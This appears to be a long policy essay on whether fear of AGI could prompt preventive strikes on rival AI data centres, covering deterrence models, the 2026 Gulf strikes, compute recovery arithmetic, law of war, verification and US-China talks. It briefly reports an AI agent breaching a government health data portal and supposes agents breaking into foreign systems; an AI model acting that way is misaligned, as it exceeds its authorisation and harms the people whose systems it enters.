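Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which fear of AGI might lead to a preventive war. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, came to the same conclusion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes its four main variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025).

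An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change is rapid and the first country to develop AGI can keep its lead. But if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as most technologies do, a country that falls behind has time to catch up.

The case for an attack also depends on how well it would work. Delaying a rival by a few months would rarely be worth a war. An attack is more tempting if AGI depends on a handful of huge data centres than if a country can spread the work over many sites. The paper therefore suggests dispersed, hardened and redundant facilities, nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to avoid heavy protection.

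The third variable is the harm the attacker would bring on itself. Sabotage may bring little, but open strikes on a nuclear power risk a general war that could be as bad for the attacker as the defeat it wanted to avoid.

The last factor is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes the stronger rival making excessive demands without ever going to war, as in Fearon's model. Britain could accept being overtaken by the United States partly because it came to see war between them as unlikely. American and Chinese leaders have less reason to think war between their countries is unlikely.

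Invented numbers show how the four factors interact. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive advantage and used it. The government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will provide such an advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the rival would then exploit it, and a 40 per cent chance that a strike would prevent it. Striking would reduce the government's expected loss by 100 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6. But the government would lose 1 by carrying out the strike, and a 5 per cent chance of starting a war in which it would lose 200 adds an expected loss of 10. The total of 11 is more than the 6 that the strike would save, so the government waits.

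If the same government comes to believe that AI is 90 per cent likely to be decisive, the strike is worth 18 and the government attacks, though nothing has changed inside the rival's data centres. But if the rival has dispersed its computers, so that a strike has only a 20 per cent chance of working, the value falls to 9 and the government waits, even with its higher estimate of AI's importance.

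Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Persuading leaders that AI will transform the world may make them take its dangers more seriously, but it may also make them readier to attack. He recognises that keeping leaders ignorant is not an attractive alternative. The best response is probably to be clear about how uncertain the forecasts are, since the calculation changes so much between a forecast of 30 per cent and one of 90 per cent.

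The finding about monopolies is a problem for both sides of the debate. A likely explanation is that a country that already has AGI knows the technology works and may expect it to make an attack safer, while a country that is behind has to risk war over something it has never seen. MAIM concentrates on the country that is behind. Its defenders can reply that preventing a monopoly also prevents a war to preserve one. That is a good reply if the sabotage works, but if it fails, the leader gets its monopoly anyway, along with proof that its rivals will attack it.

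Role-playing games give a little evidence about how people behave in a race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one in which teams play governments and technology companies. Its developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". This shows that the idea of using force comes readily to people who accept the premise. But players don't have to live with a nuclear war afterwards, and a game about an AI race starts from the premise that AI will matter enormously.

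Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect more caution from real governments. Superintelligence is still a theory, so many leaders will dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. The same complacency could also lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues think caution might fail if it became obvious that a rival's AI was improving itself very rapidly. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to avoid a strategic setback.

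An AI race could also lead to war without anyone deciding to bomb a data centre. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and one government may have secretly hacked the other's military systems, so each may believe that it is stronger. This is Fearon's problem of private information. Taiwan adds to the risk of war, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it. A race would make both sides care more about who controls the island.

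### Do threats calm or provoke?

Much of the disagreement over MAIM is about how large a shift in power AI could cause. Hendrycks and Khoja think one country could suddenly pull far ahead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so no single moment would give anyone complete dominance. He admits that leaders may see it differently, though he finds little sign so far that American or Chinese officials expect a sudden defeat.

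How AI develops could settle part of this dispute. Mazarr and Fearon will seem to have underestimated how quickly power can shift if AI takes over research and the leader's advantage keeps growing. But if rivals keep catching up within months, states that follow MAIM will have threatened war over a temporary lead. Governments may have to choose a policy before they find out, and they will struggle to judge a rival's lead without better ways to observe its research.

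Hendrycks and Khoja, Arnold, and Mazarr all want governments to know more about each other's AI, but they disagree about whether governments should leave their projects vulnerable to attack. Under MAIM, each side would remain vulnerable so that nobody could safely make a bid for dominance. Mazarr wants the United States to harden, disperse and hide parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody gains by attacking it. He would combine this with formal promises between governments not to attack each other's AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

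Hardening and dispersal make sense under Burdette and Demelash's framework because they reduce what an attacker can hope to achieve. Hiding data centres is riskier because it gives rivals more reason to suspect the worst, which is the situation in which Debs and Monteiro expect attacks on innocent states. Mazarr, who recommends concealment, also wants Washington to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, which will be harder if China conceals its data centres too.

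The deepest disagreement is over how a threatened government would respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country whose rivals can wreck its project will slow down and negotiate. Mazarr thinks it will hurry, because a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* supports the prediction that states will turn to sabotage, but gives no reason to think that sabotage will ease tensions between them. Its game-theory model starts with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the players end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the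 situation less stable. As with any such model, the results depend on the payoffs its designer chose.

The historical evidence is also mixed. Moscow's hints in 1969 that it might attack China's nuclear sites seem to have helped persuade Beijing to negotiate. But MAIM requires governments to carry out sabotage when threats fail, as well as to make threats. The nearest precedent for such sabotage is the explosion at Natanz in April 2021, after which Iran enriched uranium to a higher level than before.

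## How much time would destroying computing hardware buy?

An attack on a rival's AI would be worth considering only if it delayed the rival long enough to matter. As far as anyone knows, no government has bombed a data centre to slow an AI project, so nobody has been able to measure such a delay. The nearest thing to a precedent is Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026.

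### The attacks in the Gulf

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near a third centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026).

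Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", so that one can take over if another fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iranian drones knocked out two of AWS's three zones in the UAE. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) adds that they badly impaired a zone in Bahrain. Customers who had counted on one zone to back up another had much less protection, and banks and payment services across the region had outages.

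Recovery has been slow. Later attacks in March and April did more damage in Bahrain, according to SMEX, a Beirut-based digital rights group. At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). On 15 September, it announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). In Bahrain, AWS had no way left to recover anything customers hadn't moved before the region went offline, and it promised its next update for early 2027 (EnterpriseAM, *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*, 2026).

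Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities" (quoted in Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026, *In the Line of Fire*). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that Iran also wanted to hurt America's Gulf allies, use up their air defences and impose economic costs. None of these aims has much to do with slowing American AI research.

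The attacks therefore don't show that a government would bomb an AI project out of fear of what it might become. They are also weak evidence of how the United States would react to a strike on its own territory, since the data centres were abroad and the United States was already bombing Iran.

They are more informative about repairs. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes the initial damage as moderate, yet some services were still down more than six months later, partly because the war continued. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, though *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) notes that nobody had independently verified this.

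A damaged site can stay offline for months while its owner keeps growing. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and it told its Gulf customers to switch to cloud regions elsewhere. Its total computing power almost certainly rose during the Gulf outage. An estimate of how long an attack would delay an AI developer therefore has to include all the computing power the developer could use, including what it could buy or borrow afterwards.

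### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Iran's stated reason matters legally because military use can make a data centre a lawful target. The law of armed conflict limits what either side may attack, regardless of who started the war. According to a legal analysis published by Just Security, Iran was in an international armed conflict with both the UAE and Bahrain, so these limits applied to its drone strikes.

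An attacker may aim only at military objectives. A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This wording comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but most governments accept the test as customary law. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) applies the test to data centres, which the law treats as objects like any other building.

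The law has no separate category for a data centre that serves both civilians and armed forces. If the military use is enough to pass the legal test, most lawyers would call the building a military objective, even if nearly all its customers are civilians. An attack on it may still be unlawful. The attacker must take feasible precautions to check the target and spare civilians, and must call off the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Deaths in a hospital that lost its computer systems would count as civilian harm if the attacker could have foreseen them. Lawyers disagree about whether lost data or a week without banking should count.

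On the public evidence, the Gulf strikes don't appear to meet this standard. The Intercept (2026) reported that it wasn't publicly known whether the armed forces used these sites, or whether the attacks had hindered any military. AWS and Google have long-term contracts with the Israeli military and share a $9 billion American defence cloud contract with Microsoft and Oracle, according to RUSI. But the legal test applies to a building, not to the company that owns it. Researchers cited by Georgia Tech point out that American rules require cloud providers to keep government and military data inside the United States or on American bases. Moving it to the Gulf would have needed special authorisation, and the researchers didn't know whether anyone had given it.

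*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, goes further and calls the attacks likely war crimes. That may be right, but it depends partly on what Iran knew about the sites, and Iran hasn't published that.

A strike on Tehran on 11 March raises a similar problem. According to CSIS, it hit a data centre linked to Bank Sepah that held salary records for the Revolutionary Guards and the regular army, and it disrupted soldiers' pay. SMEX cites reports from civil society groups that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in the city. Paying soldiers helps a country keep fighting, but many lawyers would want a closer connection to military action. The US Department of Defense takes a broader view and accepts some targets that merely sustain a war effort. That view would also make it easier for an enemy to justify attacking American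 data centres, since so much of the economy runs on them.

For an AI project, much depends on the test's "purpose" criterion, which covers intended future use. A data centre training a model for the armed forces in wartime might qualify before the model was finished. A centre doing general research probably wouldn't, because the hope of preventing some unknown future weapon is not a definite military advantage. In peacetime the attacker would also need a right to use force, and a rival's research doesn't provide one.

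### A simple recovery calculation

Suppose an attack destroys a fraction *f* of a country's AI chips, and the surviving stock then doubles every *d* months. It will take

d × log₂(1/(1 − f)) months

to return to its former size. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. A country that has lost half its chips needs one doubling. If it has lost nine tenths, the remaining tenth must grow tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings. With a doubling time of 10 months, recovery takes 10 months in the first case and about 33 in the second.

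A doubling time of ten months is now probably too slow. At the start of 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's total AI computing power had doubled roughly every seven months since 2022. A single country's computing power may grow faster or slower than the world average, but seven months is a better starting point, and it cuts the recovery times to 7 and 23 months.

Even these figures may be too long, because the formula assumes that growth depends on the chips that survived. This makes sense if a company pays for new chips with the income from its old ones. But if the factories are untouched and someone is still willing to pay, new chips will arrive on the original schedule, however many old ones the attack destroyed. In that case recovery takes only d × log₂(1 + f) months:

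| Share of chips destroyed | Growth from survivors, d = 10 | Growth from survivors, d = 7 | Deliveries on schedule, d = 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 90% | 33 months | 23 months | 6 to 7 months |
| 99% | 66 months | 47 months | 7 months |

The last column never exceeds seven months, because a country whose stock doubles in seven months will receive as many chips in that time as it had on the day of the attack. Even after regaining its old level, though, the country would still be behind its original plan. A year after losing nine tenths of its chips, it would be about three months behind, with about 2.4 times as much compute as it had before the attack, compared with 3.3 times if the attack hadn't happened.

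Losing the chip factories would cause a much longer delay. If replacing them took three years and no other source could fill the gap, the stock couldn't grow during that time, and recovery from even a 50 per cent loss would take at least 40 months. Most of the loss would be chips that hadn't been made yet, because a stock that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold in three years, although growth that fast may well not last that long. But American developers depend heavily on factories in Taiwan, and Chinese developers still rely on many imported chips. An attacker that destroyed those factories would also damage its own AI industry, and would probably start a much wider war than a raid on data centres would.

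*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the United States has about ten times as much total compute as China and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. Losing nine tenths of one's chips is also a tenfold reduction, so the simple formula's figure of 23 months is close to the top of that range.

Better software could bring the delay closer to one year. Suppose researchers halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, while the country's chip capacity doubles every seven months. Its *effective* compute would then double about every 3.7 months, and it would make up a tenfold loss in about 12 months. This probably understates the delay, because researchers would have fewer chips for the experiments that lead to better software.

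The American lead also makes the same attack less useful to China. If Alexander's estimate is right, China could destroy half of American AI compute and the United States would still have five times as much as China. China would have to destroy nine tenths of it to draw level.

### What survives

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in files. In the Gulf, customers permanently lost data that they had stored only in the damaged zones. A leading AI developer would almost certainly keep copies of its weights elsewhere. Its researchers and their methods would also survive an attack on its computers, as Iraq's nuclear scientists survived the raid on Osirak.

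With fewer chips, the developer would take longer to train its next model and could run fewer copies of its current one. But if a government attacked because the current model was already dangerous, that model would still exist afterwards. To prevent a dangerous model from being created, the government would have to attack before training finished, when it would be much harder to tell what the model could do.

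Competition between developers limits the delay too. If an attack destroyed everything the leading company owned, but a second company in the same country was only four months behind, the country would lose at most about four months. Alexander thinks most advances also spread quickly from one country to the other, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal the weights of an American model. An attacker would therefore struggle to destroy every copy of what its rival had learned.

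A short delay can also be more tempting when the gap between rivals is small. If China were six months behind and could set the United States back by seven, it would lead by a month. It would keep that lead only if the United States didn't destroy Chinese data centres in return, which would be an obvious way to retaliate.

Spreading computers across more sites reduces the damage from an attack. If an attacker destroyed ten sites holding 60 per cent of a country's compute, recovery would take about nine months by the first formula. If the country had spread its computers more widely, so that those ten sites held only 20 per cent, recovery would take just over two months.

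The Gulf states are already moving this way. The UAE had planned to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, but is considering a network of data centres across the country instead, EnterpriseAM reports, citing Reuters. Oracle is adding data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), an Oracle executive said the company is reluctant to disclose all their locations. He also said customers were interested in a "digital embassy", which would let them move a protected national computing service to another country if its home country came under threat.

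Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that physical protection is expensive and may still fail against sustained attacks. EnterpriseAM reports that construction has generally continued on more than $100 billion of Gulf AI projects, but a consultant told the publication that some developers' boards had become more cautious about further commitments. An attack can therefore slow a country down by making its data centres more expensive to build and insure, even if it destroys few of them.

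### A model of strikes on the United States and China

A published computer model combines several of these effects to estimate how far the destruction of compute would set back American and Chinese AI. It compares the date at which a country would reach advanced AI without an attack to the date after one. The main inputs are:

- how much effective compute a country would need to build an AI researcher better than any human, or a superintelligence;
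- a forecast of the world's chip supply, with China's share falling from about 14 to 9 per cent as the United States closes off imports, smuggling and remote access;
- an estimate of how quickly software improves when researchers have more compute;
- how much compute the attacker destroys, whether chip production is lost too, and whether the attacks continue.

In the model, the delay is roughly one to five years, but some attacks cause a much shorter one. A single attack on existing data centres has little effect on the overall timetable, even if it destroys 90 per cent of a country's compute, because new chips soon replace the old ones. The last column of the table shows the same effect.

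If the attacker destroys chip production instead, the longest delay is nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early, before the rival has installed most of the chips it needs. Destroying both adds little to the longest delay, but the delay then shrinks less if the attack comes later. No attack in the last year before superintelligence produced a delay of more than three years in any scenario. The attacker could gain more time by destroying nearly all new compute as it came online, but that would mean a long war against a nuclear-armed country.

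Governments would have the clearest evidence of danger shortly before a rival succeeded, when an attack would gain the least time. An earlier attack would gain more, but governments would have to base it on the kind of forecast Bismarck distrusted.

The victim can also recover much of the loss by nationalising its surviving chips. Suppose a country has 100 units of AI compute. Its leading developer owns 20, and uses 12 for research and 8 to serve customers. An attack destroys 80 of the 100 units. The government then gives the leading developer nine tenths of what is left, for research only. The developer now has 18 units for research, 50 per cent more than before the attack. With these invented numbers, the attack would have to destroy about 87 per cent of the country's compute before the developer had less for research than it started with.

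In the published model, the government also gives the leading developer nine tenths of the surviving compute, which nearly cancels the effect of a large attack on both data centres and chip production. After a weaker attack, the leading developer can end up with more compute than it would otherwise have had. This reallocation would make less difference in a country that had already pooled its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will pool its chips even without an attack, by building clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one of its laboratories can keep up with the Americans.

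Several of the model's assumptions are weak:

- The victim keeps building at full speed, with its government paying if private investors leave. A country that lost its nerve, or its investors, would take longer to recover.
- The government can pool surviving chips immediately. In practice they would be in different places and under different owners, and would be hard to use together for one large training run.
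- AI greatly speeds up AI research. If it doesn't, the victim will depend more on new chips, and software will make up less of the loss.
- Forecasts of chip supply and software progress hold for years ahead, although public data on China's compute are sparse.
- Only computing hardware is lost. The model leaves out the war that might follow, which could ruin both countries' AI industries or do far worse.

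The first and last assumptions matter most. They may understate the delay, but mainly because they leave out the fear and destruction that would make an attack so dangerous. For data centres alone, a delay of a few months to about two years seems more likely than one of five years. Official estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme after the June 2025 strikes happen to cover the same range.

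The value of that time would depend on what the attacker could do with it. An attacker that wanted to negotiate limits on AI would have to do so with a government it had just bombed. If it wanted time for safety research, the strike would probably make its rival's research more secret and more military, because the victim would be likely to move its most advanced work into protected sites under military control and give priority to AI that could defend it against another attack.

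## Could a rising state make its restraint believable?

Bombing a rival's data centres would probably gain little time, and the commitment problem behind the attack would remain. Better communication can't solve that problem by itself. A step makes a preventive attack less attractive only if it limits what the rising state could do later, leaves that state worse off if it breaks its promise of restraint, or reduces what its rival could gain by attacking now.

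### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on AI development: protecting the target, threatening the attacker, or reassuring the rival.

A government can protect its data centres by defending them against missiles, hiding them, hardening them or keeping spare capacity elsewhere. In the earlier example, the declining state fought because it had a 0.7 chance of winning now and would have only 0.3 next year. If its rival's defences had cut its chance of winning now below 0.38, waiting could have been the better choice, even if it didn't trust its rival at all.

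Protection is expensive, and a government must pay for it in advance, whether or not anyone was going to attack. It also slows AI development, and private companies may resist the loss of efficiency. An attacker can look for whatever the defender left exposed. Even good defences may not deter a cheap attack. If a cyberattack costs 0.1 and success would be worth 10, even a 2 per cent chance of success makes it worthwhile on average. Mueller also counts destroying the rival's means of attack as a form of protection, but that would itself be a preventive attack.

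Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy relies largely on protection. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, however the race turns out. They took the idea from the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

Rideout could ease the commitment problem without requiring trust. If American countermeasures meant that a rival's AI reduced the American chance of winning a war only slightly, as in the earlier example where it fell from 0.7 to 0.68, the United States would have no reason to attack. But nobody knows what weapons that AI would make possible. Some countermeasures, such as spare computers, threaten no one, but China might see others, such as better missile defences, as an American attempt to escape retaliation.

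Threatening to retaliate may be cheaper, because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. But a threat to destroy the attacker's AI industry may not deter an attack. A state losing the AI race might gladly give up its own weaker industry to cripple the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. The victim therefore has to threaten something worse, and the attacker may doubt that the victim would risk a wider war over damaged computers. A precise red line makes the threat clearer, but it also shows the rival how far it can safely go.

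Covert attacks are the hardest to deter by threatening retaliation. Suppose an attacker would gain 5 from an attack and lose 20 from retaliation. The threat deters only if the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and responds is above 25 per cent. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a hacker or saboteur might reasonably expect a better chance of staying unidentified. Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. He recommends improving a country's ability to trace attacks, which makes retaliation more credible without threatening anyone who hasn't attacked.

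Reassurance is meant to make peace more attractive. Mueller's examples include technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies, openness about AI projects, and leaving some infrastructure vulnerable, as MAIM recommends. But sharing technology makes the rival stronger, and leaving data centres exposed means giving up full protection for them. American AI is also spread across many private companies, so the government would struggle to make all of it vulnerable.

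Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, so that a state would lose them by breaking its word. Statements of good intentions do much less, because foreign governments judge them against the state's reputation, which changes slowly. Mazarr proposes that states pledge not to attack each other's AI. He accepts that there is too little trust for these pledges to work alone, and treats them as a base for other measures.

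### What inspectors would have to see

Inspection could make a promise of restraint easier to believe, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the same collection, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control.

Nuclear inspectors visit specialised plants and learn little there about a country's tanks, aircraft or wider economy. The same AI model, however, might plan deliveries for a company and supplies for an army. To confirm that a system had no military use, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner used it. That could expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. Each government might therefore prefer an arms race to an agreement, even if both would gain from restraint.

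Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies could require military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on distinct chips or use separate networks. They point out that policy has separated similar technologies before. In the early 1960s, the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos while space rockets still stood above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart.

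Companies might join to avoid losing customers. American chemical firms supported a treaty banning chemical weapons partly because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost them up to $600 million a year.

A government that wants to cheat can leave the watermark off. Inspectors would then have to examine supposedly civilian systems, which is the intrusion the cartel is meant to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe answer that common standards and regular audits would make secret programmes harder to run. They also say that an agreement is possible only if a secret lead would be short and bring limited benefits, and if the first country to reach AGI couldn't use it to eliminate its rivals. Under those conditions the commitment problem is already fairly mild, so the cartel is least likely to work in the case that Hendrycks and Khoja fear most.

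### Counting chips

A limit on total compute would avoid part of this difficulty, because inspectors wouldn't have to know whether the work was civilian or military. They would need to know how many chips a country had, how fast the chips were and how long they ran.

Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If 100,000 of them run at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, they do about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips would need almost five years to do the same. Inspectors could therefore miss a few thousand chips and still be fairly confident that nobody was secretly doing a training run of that size.

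Better software weakens this confidence over time. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, as the earlier calculation assumed, after two years the hidden cluster could reach that result in about 225 days. A fixed limit would gradually become less useful, so governments would have to keep lowering it and looking for smaller clusters.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) separates two claims a country would have to prove. The first is that it has no powerful AI systems its rivals don't know about. Counting chips helps with this, though it might require intrusive tracking of compute across the whole country. The second is that its known systems can't, or won't, help it overpower anyone. Counting chips provides almost no evidence for this claim. Even if a developer trained a model to refuse to help, anyone with access to the weights could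 cheaply undo the training, so inspectors would also have to check that nobody had altered the model.

Proposals for verification were well ahead of the technology in early 2026. Researchers have proposed building mechanisms into chips to enforce agreed limits, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that these could take several more years to develop. Patell and Guest also describe the tools for checking what an AI system can do as relatively young.

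A verified limit on compute would ease the commitment problem, because the rising state would have less power to abuse later. It is the nearest AI equivalent to the naval limits in Chadefaux's account of how states restrain their own growth. But compute is also valuable to the civilian economy, so each government would give up much more than it would by limiting warships. To prove that it has no secret data centres, a country would also have to show its rival where all its data centres are, and the rival could use that information to attack them. This makes inspection hard to combine with Mazarr's advice to hide parts of the AI infrastructure.

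### Promising not to overpower anyone

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could build powerful AI and still convince its rivals that it wouldn't use the AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that AI would necessarily give a country that much power, but think the fear of such power could be enough to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja had assumed that no such promise could be believed.

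A public promise can help if breaking it would do enough harm to the government that made it. In Patell and Guest's model, that harm has to be at least as large as the gain from overpowering the rival. If the gain is 100 and the harm to the country's reputation is 10, the promise isn't credible. If the harm were above 100, even an aggressive government would keep its word, so the rival wouldn't need to know whether the government was aggressive.

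Ordinary damage to a state's reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country profited. Other governments usually punish a cheater in later dealings, but a country with overwhelming power might no longer need their cooperation. Its leaders could also change, or become more ambitious as their power grew.

Spending money to demonstrate good intentions doesn't make a state's restraint believable either. A government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would have even more reason to spend it than a sincere one, since it would gain more from avoiding an attack until its AI was ready.

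Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several modest measures. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, strengthen Congress's control over the use of force, and instruct American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Stronger rules would make it harder for a president to use force, though a later Congress could repeal them. An instruction to an AI system would be weaker, because a developer could change it and rivals would have trouble checking it.

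Their more speculative ideas would change incentives more directly. For example, the United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. Unlike a payment made in advance, this gives even an aggressive government something to lose later. But a country with overwhelming power might accept losing the chips, or try to take them back by force. The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf also show that computers kept abroad can be caught in someone else's war.

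Another idea is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would have to be sure that these weapons made up most of the American arsenal, and that nobody could fake an attack to trigger them. A weapon that stops working outside a set area would be easier to design and check.

Patell and Guest also consider penalties that take effect automatically. Their precedent is the 2015 arrangement under which UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. When the sanctions returned in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that an automatic penalty can still depend on governments to carry it out. Their version for AI would disable important assets, such as military data centres, if a system detected an American first strike. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty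 today, and a false alarm could leave it defenceless.

Their case is stronger when the rival is uncertain. Suppose China thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI can make one country dominant, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use its power to crush China. If being crushed would be a loss of 100 for China, its expected loss from waiting is 100 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5. If an attack would certainly remove the danger at a loss of 5, China would attack. Measures that reduced the chance of a dominant United States crushing China from 50 to 30 per cent would cut the expected loss from waiting to 4.5, and China would wait.

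In this example, the United States doesn't have to remove all doubt. But if China were certain that AI would bring dominance and that the United States would get it first, China's expected loss would still be 30, and it would attack. Modest measures can therefore calm a moderate fear, but a severe fear would require the measures governments are least willing to accept.

### When talking can help

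In Philip Root's game-theory model for RAND, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and the value of talking depends on what each side wants. The model treats the two countries as the main players, although private companies do most of the AI development. Root first has each country choose once. When they choose repeatedly, the rivalry becomes less stable. This is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later, but that may not work if one breakthrough could end the game.

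Root finally adds dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and loss of control. These could make it rational to cooperate in limiting the spread of the technology. Invented payoffs show how. In the last column, each country loses 1.5 from a shared danger whenever either of them chooses sabotage:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff | Own payoff with a shared danger |
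|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Sabotage | Cooperate | 4 | 2.5 |
| Cooperate | Sabotage | 0 | −1.5 |
| Sabotage | Sabotage | 1 | −0.5 |

Without the shared danger, a country would choose sabotage even if its rival sincerely promised to cooperate, so talking changes nothing. The shared danger makes each country prefer to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, though it still prefers sabotage if it expects sabotage. Talking can then prevent a conflict, because a country that says it will cooperate has a reason to mean it.

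An earlier game-theory study from RAND also found that cooperation becomes possible if both governments decide that the risks of rushing outweigh the advantage of being first. Cooperation therefore depends largely on whether American and Chinese leaders believe that rushing endangers both countries. If they think the main risk is that the other country wins, they are still in a situation where talking doesn't help.

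### The American and Chinese talks

President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold talks on AI during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference seems to be mostly about Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

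Both governments said the next exchange would be held by the end of November. That month Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said work on the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing the incident channel. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control, according to a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

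The two governments still had practical questions to settle after the summit. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on to each other. Triolo thinks a likely case is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

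Such accidents are a realistic worry, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If something similar happened in China during a crisis, Chinese officials might think the American government had ordered it. A quick explanation could stop them from retaliating, if they believed it. In Schelling's terms, the channel would make a warning system less prone to false alarms, which helps more against preemptive attacks than preventive ones.

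The channel doesn't change the commitment problem, because the published agreement doesn't limit either country's chips, data centres or models. If China feared where it would stand in five years, a prompt report about a runaway AI agent wouldn't ease that fear. The dialogue is also mainly for communication, though it could do more if it convinced both governments that they faced a shared danger, or led to limits that each could check.

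Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support for now. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. Progress could be slow, as it was with nuclear arms control. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when each could count the other's missile silos from space.
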